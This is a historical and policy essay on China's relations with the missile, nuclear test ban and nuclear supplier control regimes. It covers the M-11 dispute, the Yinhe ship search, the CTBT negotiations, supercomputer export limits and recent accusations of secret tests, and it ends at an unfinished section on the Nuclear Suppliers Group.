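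The MTCR's control list, the Annex, has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones above the threshold, the factories that make them, and major subsystems such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members show the greatest restraint in exporting these, and the guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting complete missiles. Category II covers rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometres or more with a lighter load, along with many components, materials and machines, most of which have other uses. Members have more freedom to approve these exports. The list covers space rockets on the same terms as missiles because the technology is almost identical, but it does not cover piloted aircraft.

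A seller could try to evade such a threshold by advertising a missile with a heavy warhead and a short range, knowing that the buyer could fit a lighter warhead to increase the range. Governments that apply the Annex must therefore consider the trade-off between range and payload. The MTCR's current *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the furthest distance the missile's design allows when it is fully fuelled and on the best trajectory, regardless of any operating limits.

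The dispute was over China's M-11, which reportedly flew 280 kilometres with a payload of 800 kilograms. China argued that the guidelines did not apply because the missile's range was under 300 kilometres. The United States answered that the same missile would fly more than 300 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms.

A rough calculation supports the American argument. A missile's greatest range, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, is v²/g, where v is its speed when the fuel runs out and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 280 kilometres therefore requires a speed of about 1,660 metres per second. This speed also equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the missile's launch weight divided by its weight without fuel. CSIS's *DF-11*, which uses the missile's name in Chinese service, gives a launch weight of 3,800 kilograms. If that includes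 the 800-kilogram payload and the exhaust leaves at 2,400 metres per second, which is plausible for solid fuel, cutting the payload to 500 kilograms raises the final speed to about 1,870 metres per second and the range to roughly 360 kilometres. Cutting the payload by only about 90 kilograms would extend the range to 300 kilometres.

The M-9 was a simpler case because it could fly about 600 kilometres with a warhead of 500 kilograms or more, which put it in Category I under any interpretation. In November 1991 Secretary of State James Baker told reporters in Beijing that Chinese officials had said their promise to follow the guidelines would cover both missiles. The officials did not confirm this themselves for the M-11.

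### Sanctions, pledges and waivers, 1991–2001

American law required the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly traded in Annex items for Category I missiles in a country outside the regime, though he could waive the penalty in the national interest. A Category II offence barred the company for two years from American export licences for Annex items and from related government contracts. For China, a clause named after Senator Jesse Helms defined the offender as all government activity affecting missiles, electronics, space systems or military aircraft, so a penalty on one trading company could reach much of the state's industry.

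The main cost to China was the loss of American satellites, which its rockets launched for paying customers. These launches already needed a presidential waiver of the 1989 sanctions, and Congress tightened satellite controls again in 1999. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a report for the US Congress, gives the dates of each round:

| American finding | Chinese step | Result |
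|---|---|---|
| June 1991: two companies sent missile technology to Pakistan | Promised to follow the guidelines, orally in November 1991 and in writing in February 1992 | Sanctions waived in March 1992 |
| August 1993: the aerospace ministry and related companies sent M-11 technology to Pakistan | Agreed in October 1994 not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold | Sanctions waived in November 1994 |
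| November 2000: companies sent missile items to Pakistan and Iran | Promised not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish a control list | Sanctions waived the same day |
| September 2001: China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation sent missile technology to Pakistan | Published the control list in August 2002 | Sanctions stayed in force for two years |

China's promises became more exact. The 1992 pledge had left the M-11 in dispute. In October 1994 China accepted that a missile's "inherent capability" determined whether the restrictions applied, whatever range and payload the maker advertised. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) noted that China's commitment was stricter than the regime's own rule in one respect, because it was an outright ban rather than a presumption of refusal. But the ban covered only complete missiles,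 and Wolfsthal noted that the Chinese foreign minister and his aides did not mention the M-11 in their statements.

American officials also gave different accounts of whether China had accepted the Annex. A 1996 State Department fact sheet said that China had committed to controls consistent with both the guidelines and the Annex. According to a 2000 Senate committee report, the department had told Congress that China had agreed only to the guidelines. Because the Annex lists the items the guidelines apply to, a promise to follow the guidelines alone left it largely unclear which components China had agreed to control, and components caused many of the later disputes.

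The pledge of 21 November 2000 addressed this gap. In Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), China said it had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It would require export licences for everything on a published list and take special care with sales to countries developing such missiles, even if the items were unlisted. The United States waived the penalties for past transfers and resumed processing satellite licences, but it sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers. When asked whether the deal was "hermetically sealed", the State Department spokesman, Richard Boucher, replied that nothing would leak if China applied the rules.

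The *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company made twelve shipments of missile components to Pakistan in the first months of 2001. The Bush administration imposed new sanctions that September. In Beijing the following February, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the Chinese to stop exempting contracts signed before the pledge.

American critics said Beijing's repeated assurances had proved unreliable. Beijing could answer that Washington was using satellite launches to extract commitments from a country that had never joined the regime. Both governments treated missile sales as something to bargain over. A leaked White House memo of March 1998 proposed more satellite launches and support for Chinese membership in exchange for effective missile export controls. At the summit that June, China reportedly offered to stop missile sales to Iran if the United States would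 rule out selling missile defences to Taiwan. The two sides agreed to neither bargain.

### What reached Pakistan

In late 1992 the State Department was investigating reports that China had delivered 24 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to *Suspected Chinese missile sale overshadows US trade visit*, an article in Arms Control Today. Kan puts the delivery at 34 missiles, in November 1992. Yet Washington imposed the August 1993 sanctions only for the transfer of components. In November 2000 it formally found for the first time that Chinese companies had also transferred Category I items.

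Boucher attributed the eight-year delay to the high standard of evidence the law required. He said the government had insisted on that standard partly because sanctions had serious diplomatic and economic consequences. An administration that wanted to keep launching satellites on Chinese rockets had little reason to reach a finding quickly.

Boucher defined Category I items as complete missiles, their major subsystems or their production facilities, so it is not entirely clear which of these he was alleging. Kan reads the finding as covering complete missiles. China denied violating the guidelines and refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed a sale of fighter aircraft to Taiwan. CSIS reports that Pakistan's Ghaznavi missile is probably based on the M-11. This physical evidence makes a substantial transfer of technology hard to doubt, but it cannot confirm how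 many missiles arrived.

It is clearer that the transfers took place than who was responsible for them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own and that the government condoned some of their activities. Most of the sanctioned companies were state-owned, but this does not show that the leadership approved each sale.

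### Who wrote the rules, and what they left out

Yanping Chen, who set out a Chinese view in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 1994, traced the dispute to China's absence from the talks that created the regime. She wrote that China would have settled the problems of definition if it had taken part, and that a voluntary arrangement had no binding force anyway. She wanted the other governments to include China in the core decision-making group.

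Wolfsthal, then an analyst at the Arms Control Association, replied that several countries that had not helped write the rules had joined later and complied fully. He doubted that China's presence would have changed a threshold based on the Scud and the weight of a simple nuclear bomb. He also pointed out that China knew how Washington interpreted the guidelines when it agreed to follow them in 1992. This is a strong answer on the M-11, but it does not address the broader complaint that a closed group had chosen which weapons to restrict.

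Wolfsthal largely conceded China's complaint about aircraft. He called American policy "a clear double standard", since the United States criticised missile exports while remaining a leading exporter of advanced aircraft. In September 1992 President Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. An F-16 can carry far more than 500 kilograms well beyond 300 kilometres, but the regime exempts piloted aircraft. Beijing said the sale broke a 1982 American commitment to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, and it walked out of talks among the permanent members of the Security Council on limiting arms sales to the Middle East.

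He thought the M-11 deliveries might have been a direct response to the sale of F-16s to Taiwan. Kan thinks it more likely that China had planned the November 1992 shipment before the sale. If so, the sale did not cause the deliveries, but it gave Beijing a good argument. A Chinese Foreign Ministry official was still using that argument in February 2002, telling the Associated Press that American arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

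The exemption for aircraft fits the entrenchment claim better than the threshold does. The regime's members did not export ballistic missiles, so they gave up little under a near-ban, and the rules did not cover the aircraft that several of them sold. Wolfsthal noted one glaring exception, the American sale of Trident missiles to Britain. Because Britain belongs to the regime, a sanctions law written for missile programmes in non-member countries did not cover that sale. China, by contrast, could earn good money as one of the few remaining sellers of ballistic missiles. It also depended on Russian and Ukrainian technology to modernise its own missiles, which gave it reasons as a buyer to dislike controls.

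None of this proves that the founders designed the regime to protect their arms industries. The records Wolfsthal describes concern nuclear delivery. He thought adding aircraft was a worthy goal but still too "hot" for Western governments.

### The rules of 2002 and the application of 2004

On 25 August 2002, just before the American deputy secretary of state arrived in Beijing to prepare a summit, China published the missile export rules it had promised. The accompanying list closely followed the Annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime. But the rules did not state the regime's strong presumption against exporting Category I items, and complete missiles came under separate arms export regulations, which the State Council and the Central Military Commission administered. President Bush welcomed the rules through his envoy but kept the 2001 sanctions in place.

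In September 2003 Washington imposed sanctions on Norinco, a large state arms company, banning imports of its products. The Helms clause could have extended the ban to an estimated $12 billion of other Chinese goods, so the administration waived that part. By 2006 Norinco and other companies under sanctions were asking American specialists for training in export control. Kan takes this as a sign that the sanctions worked, at least on companies with foreign business to lose. In 2011, however, Norinco was one of three Chinese companies that tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya despite UN sanctions.

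China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in July 2004, according to an Arms Control Association article reproduced by China Digital Times. Membership would have exempted China from some American sanctions and given it access to shared intelligence and a say over the regime's list of controlled items. Critics in Washington opposed admission for these reasons and because they feared China would obstruct decisions. In the weeks before the members met in Seoul that October, the United States sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for missile proliferation. Beijing called the sanctions "wrong practices".

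The 34 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) could not reach the consensus needed to admit China in 2004. *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (Arms Control Today, 2004) quotes an American official who said "They're not there yet," citing doubts about Chinese export controls and behaviour. Ten other countries, including Romania and Slovenia, also failed to get in that year, so refusal alone did not show hostility to China. Bulgaria attended its first plenary meeting as a new member, according to the MTCR (2004).

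At the next annual meeting, in Madrid in 2005, the members avoided the question of Chinese membership. SpaceNews read this as a sign that China had only a remote chance of joining what it called an "exporters' cartel". *China and the MTCR*, a 2021 blog post that quotes Global Times, mentions five rounds of dialogue on Chinese membership and on control lists. India joined in 2016. In April 2026, NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed China's application as under review, so China had no vote on the regime's control list, although it had adopted most of it.

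China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not mention the application in its 2025 account of non-proliferation policy. In the part on missiles, the ministry says that China is open to all proposals for strengthening controls and mentions China's work on a United Nations panel of experts.

### The Yinhe, July–September 1993

The *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, left China in mid-July 1993. American intelligence agencies believed it was carrying chemicals to Iran for making mustard gas (thiodiglycol) and nerve gas (thionyl chloride). In ADST's oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018), an American diplomat recalled that officials thought the intelligence was fairly good but saw a possibility that "we were being set up". The CIA also worried that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington told them of its suspicions. The officials decided to assume that the Chinese government did not know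 what its companies were shipping, and to ask the Foreign Ministry about the cargo.

At first the Americans avoided publicity and tried to persuade Beijing to call the ship home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. In early August China made the dispute public. It accused Washington of "bullying" and said that the cargo for Iran, which would go through Dubai, was paper products, metals and machine parts.

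American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* in and around the Persian Gulf for nearly a month, while American diplomats spent days trying to persuade several Gulf states to let it dock for inspection. The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin told US congressmen the ship was not carrying the chemicals, and that China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai. *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 24 August 1993) described an emerging compromise under which the ship would dock at Dammam in Saudi Arabia and Saudi officials would direct the search.

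American experts advised the Saudi inspectors, and Chinese officials also took part. By 3 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Wu Jianmin, had announced that neither chemical was in the cargo loaded in China, including goods sent on from Hong Kong. The Los Angeles Times (1993) noted that it was still unclear whether the inspectors had checked all 600 containers.

On Saturday 4 September the State Department spokesman, Mike McCurry, acknowledged in a written statement that the inspection of the 600 containers "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship". He called the inconvenience to the ship and to the Saudi and Chinese governments "unfortunate" and thanked both governments for their cooperation, but he did not apologise. He said the original information had come from "a number of credible sources", which he did not name.

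The next day China demanded a public apology and compensation for its financial losses. Its statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, called the affair an example of American arrogance as "self-styled world cop". The United States provided neither. A senior American official, speaking anonymously, said he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, only that people had seen the United States act.

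### Did Washington cut off the ship's navigation?

In a popular Chinese version of the story, the United States cut off the *Yinhe*'s access to GPS and left the ship drifting, and China then decided to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. Accounts of this story often cite no supporting document. The Los Angeles Times report on the result of the inspection describes the ships and planes that followed the *Yinhe* but does not mention any loss of navigation.

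Technical details also count against the usual account. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, and a ship's receiver only picks up the signal, so the operators cannot disconnect a single vessel. The US Navy could have jammed the signal around the ship, but nobody has documented this. Washington could also have degraded the civilian signal over a wide area, and until May 2000 it deliberately kept that signal less accurate than the military one for all users. The resulting error of about a hundred metres would not leave a freighter lost at sea, and ships in 1993 also navigated by radar, compass and charts.

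BeiDou also predates the incident. The engineer Chen Fangyun proposed a two-satellite system in 1983, and Chinese engineers tested the idea with communications satellites in 1989. The government approved the project in 1994 and launched the first satellites in 2000. Approval came within about a year of the *Yinhe* affair, so the humiliation may have helped the project's supporters win funding. But the 1991 Gulf War had already shown armies what satellite navigation could do. Another popular account dates the decision to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when Chinese forces supposedly lost track of missiles because of GPS, but the government had approved the project two years earlier. Both stories have probably lasted because they express a real fear of depending on a system that a rival controls.

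### Secret intelligence and a joint search

Chinese writers concluded that American accusations based on secret sources could be wrong and that Washington would not accept responsibility for the mistake. *Yinhe incident shows US bad light*, a comment in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, said that "ungrounded information" from the intelligence services had disgraced America. In the United States, the Los Angeles Times warned that China and other countries might use the case to dismiss later allegations, and Robert Gates, a former CIA director, feared that it would make officials "super-cautious".

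Kan describes the Chinese reaction as long-lasting and emotional. She thinks it made China harder to recruit for the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort begun in 2003 to stop suspicious shipments. The failure to find banned weapons in Iraq after the invasion that year gave Beijing another reason to doubt American intelligence. A Chinese spokesman objected in 2004 that the initiative might allow military interceptions that international law does not permit. That year John Bolton, the American official in charge of arms control, said China had quietly helped with several interceptions and blocked chemicals bound for North Korea.

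The *Yinhe* result also did not clear Chinese exporters in general. In May 1997 the United States sanctioned five Chinese citizens, two Chinese companies and a Hong Kong firm over chemical weapons supplies to Iran.

American officials privately maintained that the chemicals had been on board when the ship left China and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford University, offered an explanation that would make both governments partly right. According to the Stanford University News Service, his sources in China told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had refused to let them leave. By his account, Beijing learned of the planned shipment only after intercepting an American agent's report. Hua thought Washington should have warned China privately before the ship sailed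 rather than complaining publicly afterwards. The Americans did first raise the matter privately, but they could only have asked for the ship to turn round after it sailed. Hua's account relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has confirmed it.

The search at Dammam established what was on the ship when it docked, but could not show what had been on the loading list in July. Both governments accepted the finding, although they did not trust each other's word or share the evidence behind the accusation. They had agreed on a third country to lead the search, and each had observers there. China objected to American inspectors checking machine tools in its factories, but it let a foreign team open the ship's containers and could then cite the result against Washington.

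## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and supercomputers, 1993–2026

On 5 October 1993, a month after the *Yinhe* dispute ended, China exploded a nuclear device and promised to help conclude a treaty against all nuclear tests "no later than 1996". China had refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, which still allowed underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would forbid every nuclear explosion, however small, and stop the five recognised nuclear powers at very different points in their testing.

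### Forty-five tests against a thousand

In *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), Sha, who had led China's negotiators in Geneva, counted 1,032 American tests, 210 French, and 45 each for Britain and China. By that count, the United States had about 23 times as many tests to learn from as China.

Chinese weapons scientists complained about disparities in arsenals and testing before the treaty talks began. Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993) records a meeting in Beijing that June between an American delegation and about 25 Chinese experts. Chen Xueyin, a senior weapons scientist, said that no country should use a test ban to limit others while preserving its own superiority. He expected the American and Russian arsenals to still be about ten times the size of the British, French and Chinese ones in 2003, and thought a ban would freeze that difference.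 Li Bin, who later became one of China's best-known arms control scholars, argued that a country that had conducted almost 1,000 tests should stop first, without requiring others to stop. He also objected to the United States setting the deadline alone while considering up to 15 more tests.

Hu Side, deputy head of China's nuclear weapons academy, had asked the visitors to keep the discussion out of the newspapers, so the speakers were not addressing the public. But Hu had agreed to a report that American officials would see, and President Clinton was then deciding whether to resume testing.

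The test totals probably exaggerate the American advantage. Robert Norris, one of the visitors, suggested that China had tested so little because it had very few types of warhead, and Hu agreed. The United States had tested some 90 types, with an average of about eleven tests each. Many of those tests were for weapons it had since retired, and China never planned to build an equally varied arsenal. But tests of retired weapons still have some value, because designers can use the records to check their calculations.

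### How to maintain a bomb without exploding it

In a modern thermonuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. The energy from this first stage then compresses and ignites a second. A computer program simulates the weapon by dividing it into many small cells and calculating, in tiny time steps, how the material in each cell moves, heats up and reacts.

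The program needs measurements of how the materials behave. In one kind of experiment, scientists replace the plutonium with another heavy metal, set off the explosives and photograph the collapsing shell with X-rays. In another, called a subcritical test, they shock real plutonium but use too little to sustain a chain reaction. Powerful lasers can briefly produce some of the conditions of a fusion explosion in a tiny capsule of fuel.

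The designers then run the program on a weapon that their country exploded years ago and compare the calculated yield with the recorded one. If the two disagree, something in the program or the measurements is wrong. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, told the Chinese that this could also train new designers, who would model old tests without seeing the results and then check how well they had done. Once the program reproduces enough past explosions, the laboratory can use it to judge whether a crack or a corroded part matters. If it does, the laboratory can remake the part to the old design.

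A faster computer lets a simulation use smaller cells and fewer simplifications, but it cannot supply missing test results. A country with 45 tests can use the same method, but it has fewer results to check its simulations against and more reason to stay close to designs it has already tested.

The United States built its Stockpile Stewardship programme on this method in 1994. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN research institute UNIDIR, one purpose was to persuade the weapons laboratories to give up testing. In August 1995 Clinton made long-term funding for the programme one of six conditions for joining a ban. The others included keeping a basic ability to resume tests and being ready to leave the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. The programme came to include subcritical tests in Nevada, a laser laboratory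 in California and a series of supercomputers. The first, ASCI Red, passed a trillion operations a second in 1996. El Capitan, installed in 2024, is more than a million times as fast.

A test ban's effect on the leading nuclear powers depends on whether simulation works. Chen expected confidence in untested weapons to decline over the years, which would help the world move towards destroying them. If he was right, a ban would slowly weaken the American arsenal too. Garwin thought the United States could keep its weapons reliable for decades, even centuries, in which case a ban would preserve its lead. Both sides at the meeting had doubts about using simulation to design new weapons. Christopher Paine, another visitor, said the American dispute was about how far designers could create them by computer alone.

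The ban does little to stop a first, simple bomb. Chen pointed out that the United States had used the Hiroshima design without testing it. Advanced thermonuclear warheads need tests, so the treaty would most hinder the move from simple bombs to thermonuclear ones. China had made that move in the 1960s, while India had yet to make it.

### What China wanted from the treaty

Negotiations opened at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. The five nuclear powers met separately to discuss which activities the treaty should permit. The United States wanted to allow nuclear yields equal to up to 1.8 kilograms of explosive and Britain about 45 kilograms, while Russia wanted 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China refused to name a figure, though other negotiators believed it would want about 500 tonnes if the treaty set a limit. Publicly, China proposed banning any weapon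 test "which releases nuclear energy" and warned that the more advanced powers would exploit loopholes to improve their weapons.

France and the United States accepted a ban on all yields in August 1995, after worldwide protests against French tests in the Pacific. China, which had tested in May 1995, agreed to the wording in March 1996 and noted that it had always opposed a yield threshold.

Other governments made the entrenchment argument more bluntly. Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who had chaired the first year of talks, said that advanced countries banned a weapon or activity for everyone else once they no longer needed it. Indonesia proposed banning supercomputer simulations as well as explosions, but withdrew the proposal early in 1996. China's own text covered only explosions, so it would not have restricted the American substitute for testing. Chen had explained in 1993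 that laboratory research was hard to inspect and had civilian uses. China also needed such research to maintain its own weapons.

China's most unpopular demand was that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Sha argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. Other delegations answered that a device for digging a canal is practically indistinguishable from a bomb. They suspected at first that China meant to trade the demand for something else, and had some reason to, because Du Shuhua, one of the Chinese experts at the 1993 meeting, had wanted to ban peaceful explosions too. But China defended the demand until June 1996, when it accepted a formula worked out with Canada. Under the formula, a review conference may consider peaceful explosions, but allowing one would take a unanimous decision there and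 then an amendment to the treaty, which also requires consensus.

The Chinese experts had considered a promise not to use nuclear weapons first more important than a test ban. Du said China could consider stopping tests if all the nuclear powers made that promise. In Geneva, China proposed an article on security assurances. Many non-aligned countries agreed with the principle but would not delay the treaty for it. The final text has no such article, and China signed it without the promise its scientists had called a precondition.

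China fought harder over what evidence could justify an inspection. The treaty set up a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. Washington also wanted governments to be able to request inspections based on "national technical means", which include their own satellites and other intelligence. China considered such information arbitrary and subjective. UNIDIR reports that both China and Pakistan claimed to have been victims of false American intelligence, and that Sha complained of a self-appointed world police. China had used almost the same words about the search of the *Yinhe* in 1993, so Sha very probably had the ship in mind, although UNIDIR's history does not mention it. The final text allows governments to use national information obtained in line with international law, which negotiators understood to rule out spying.

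Sha called the number of votes needed to launch an inspection a "make or break" issue. A 51-member Executive Council would decide. The United States wanted a simple majority of 26 votes, and China wanted two-thirds, or 34, because it feared that the United States and its allies could outvote it. Sha came down to three-fifths after making sure that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. He and the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, settled on 30 votes. This was the only substantive change to the chairman's draft of 28 June.

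China lost on security assurances and gave up nearly everything on peaceful explosions, but it won a real concession on inspections. It could bargain this way because it was one of the five nuclear powers, which held private meetings and rotated the chair weekly, as Sha recalled in the Wilson Center interview. India and the rest of the conference were excluded from those meetings, and non-aligned delegations complained in 1995 about thresholds that the five were discussing among themselves.

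### Why China signed and has not ratified

China carried out its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. It had tested 38 times by the June 1993 meeting and carried out seven more tests after it. Chen had told the visitors that China needed only a few more, for a type of explosive less likely to go off by accident.

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India voting against. China signed on 24 September, directly after the United States.

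CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* summarises a report by Zou Yunhua, an army officer who served on the Chinese delegation, on why China accepted the treaty text. She writes that China thought the text was the best it could get, wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth, wished to follow an international trend towards cooperation, and already had an effective force for self-defence. *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (Zou, 1999) identifies her as a senior colonel in the body that managed China's weapons programmes, so she knew the military's interests well, but she was also explaining her own delegation's work to foreigners. Her last reason probably mattered most to the army. A country that wanted only a small force able to retaliate could accept stopping at 45 tests, which would have been a serious handicap for one trying to match the American arsenal.

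The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. China, Russia and Britain insisted that India, Pakistan and Israel be among them, even though India warned that it would not join. This meant China would not be bound while India remained free to test, as India did in May 1998. The requirement has also kept the treaty from taking effect, because nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

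Beijing says the treaty is before its legislature. In a statement from about 2013, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it was confident that China would "never become the obstacle". A year later, Sha more frankly blamed American behaviour for the delay and said he firmly believed that China would ratify if the United States did.

The US Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999. Opponents doubted that simulation could replace testing and that anyone could detect small secret explosions. The vote is hard to reconcile with the view that the ban served mainly to protect an American lead. Sha took it as further evidence that Washington wanted overwhelming superiority, the same aim that the scientists of 1993 had seen in an American decision to support a ban. Either choice is little evidence for a theory that explains both equally well, though different groups in Washington could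 have pursued superiority in different ways.

### A limit measured in MTOPS

Countries that stop testing nuclear weapons depend more on computers, and the United States was restricting the computers that China could buy. These controls were much older than the treaty. In the 1990s they were based on millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which rated a machine's theoretical speed, whereas the compute thresholds later proposed for AI count the operations actually performed.

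In a simplified version of the calculation, a processor that runs at 500 million cycles a second and completes two operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle scores 1,000 MTOPS. Operations on 32-bit numbers count for two-thirds as much. In a machine whose processors share one memory, each processor after the first adds three-quarters of its own score, so a server with eight of these 1,000-MTOPS processors scores 1,000 plus seven times 750, or 6,250 MTOPS.

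American rules had defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 1,500 in 1994. From 1995 they set two limits for China and about fifty other countries, depending on the buyer. An American company needed a licence to sell China anything faster than this:

| Limit announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
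| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials raised the civilian limit 27-fold in just over six years because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which exporters still had to notify the government before a sale to China. Apple ran a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks. The limit also applied only to single machines, so it did not stop users from linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster.

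Congress was more worried about computer exports. After the 1995 change in export controls, American companies sold China several hundred fast computers, and one made by Sun Microsystems ended up at a military institute in Changsha. China returned it in 1997. The House Select Committee that examined American exports to China warned in 1999 that Beijing would need such machines more if it stopped nuclear testing. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system for controlling these exports was ineffective. In 2006 Washington replaced MTOPS, its measure of computer performance, with one better suited to machines with many processors.

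Later American controls named specific buyers. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres and said it believed two of their machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, were used in "nuclear explosive activities". The decision stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. China's work on such processors predated the ban, as an earlier Sunway machine had used them in 2011, but the ban strengthened the case for funding it.

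By the 2010s, China had closed the gap in raw computing speed despite decades of export controls, but it could not catch up in nuclear test data without breaking its testing moratorium.

### Accusations of secret tests, 2025–2026

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later he said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests would involve other parts of a weapon and no nuclear explosion. Beijing denied testing in secret. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by Global Times (2025), had already said that China kept to its moratorium. China also cites its restraint. In a statement published by CTBTO (2022), the treaty's organisation in Vienna, it claims to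 have conducted the fewest tests of any nuclear-weapon state, though by Sha's count Britain conducted the same number.

The United States made its accusation specific on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its activity by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China's ambassador, Shen Jian, rejected this as a false narrative and blamed the United States for worsening the arms race.

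Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. American officials then pointed to a signal from a station in Kazakhstan. The organisation confirmed two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, but could not determine their cause. Its network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, so a smaller or muffled one could go undetected. The faint signal and the lack of detections at other stations therefore do not establish whether China conducted a test. The United States may have better evidence that it has not published, but China had refused in Geneva to trust evidence of that kind.

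Chen had warned in 1993 that tests with yields below 1,000 tonnes could have great military value and might go undetected. The treaty would allow an on-site inspection to investigate a suspected test if 30 members of the Executive Council voted for one. No government can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

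## China inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2004–2026

India's nuclear test of May 1974 prompted the main exporters of nuclear technology to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). India had produced the plutonium in a reactor from Canada that used heavy water from the United States. It called the explosion peaceful, and its agreement with Canada may have allowed peaceful explosions. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs 2024) cites declassified documents showing that India's agreement with the United States did not allow them. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975.

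China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group only in 2004. Although it had once called the NPT a fraud, in 2016 it led the opposition to admitting India on the grounds that India did not belong to the treaty.

### What the suppliers agreed

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) keeps two lists. The "trigger list", published in 1978, covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. Exporting one triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. In 1992 the members added a second list of some 65 dual-use items, because Iraq, an NPT member, had bought uncontrolled goods and used them to secretly build controlled equipment.

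Before a member approves an export from the trigger list, the buyer's government must give formal assurances about how it will use the goods. As in the other supplier regimes, each member issues its own licences. But if one member refuses to sell a dual-use item, the others are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. The group changes its guidelines and admits new members by consensus, so any of its 48 governments can block a change or a new member.

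The most important rule dates from a meeting of 27 governments, not including China, in Warsaw in April 1992. Under the NPT, an exporter only has to make sure that safeguards cover what it sells. A country outside the treaty could therefore let inspectors into an imported reactor and make plutonium for bombs at another site. According to the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), the governments agreed to supply trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty's cut-off date.

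The rule had two exceptions. A member could still sell items essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. The rule also did not apply to "existing agreements and contracts", although the governments stressed the importance of making all supplies conform to it. Russia later used the safety exception to send fuel to a nuclear power plant in India. China relied on the exception for older contracts.

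Outsiders suspect the group of trying to deprive them of nuclear technology. The group denies this and states that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. India and Pakistan have such programmes, and Hibbs writes that the group's members saw them as the main targets from the beginning.

### China's entry and the Chashma reactors

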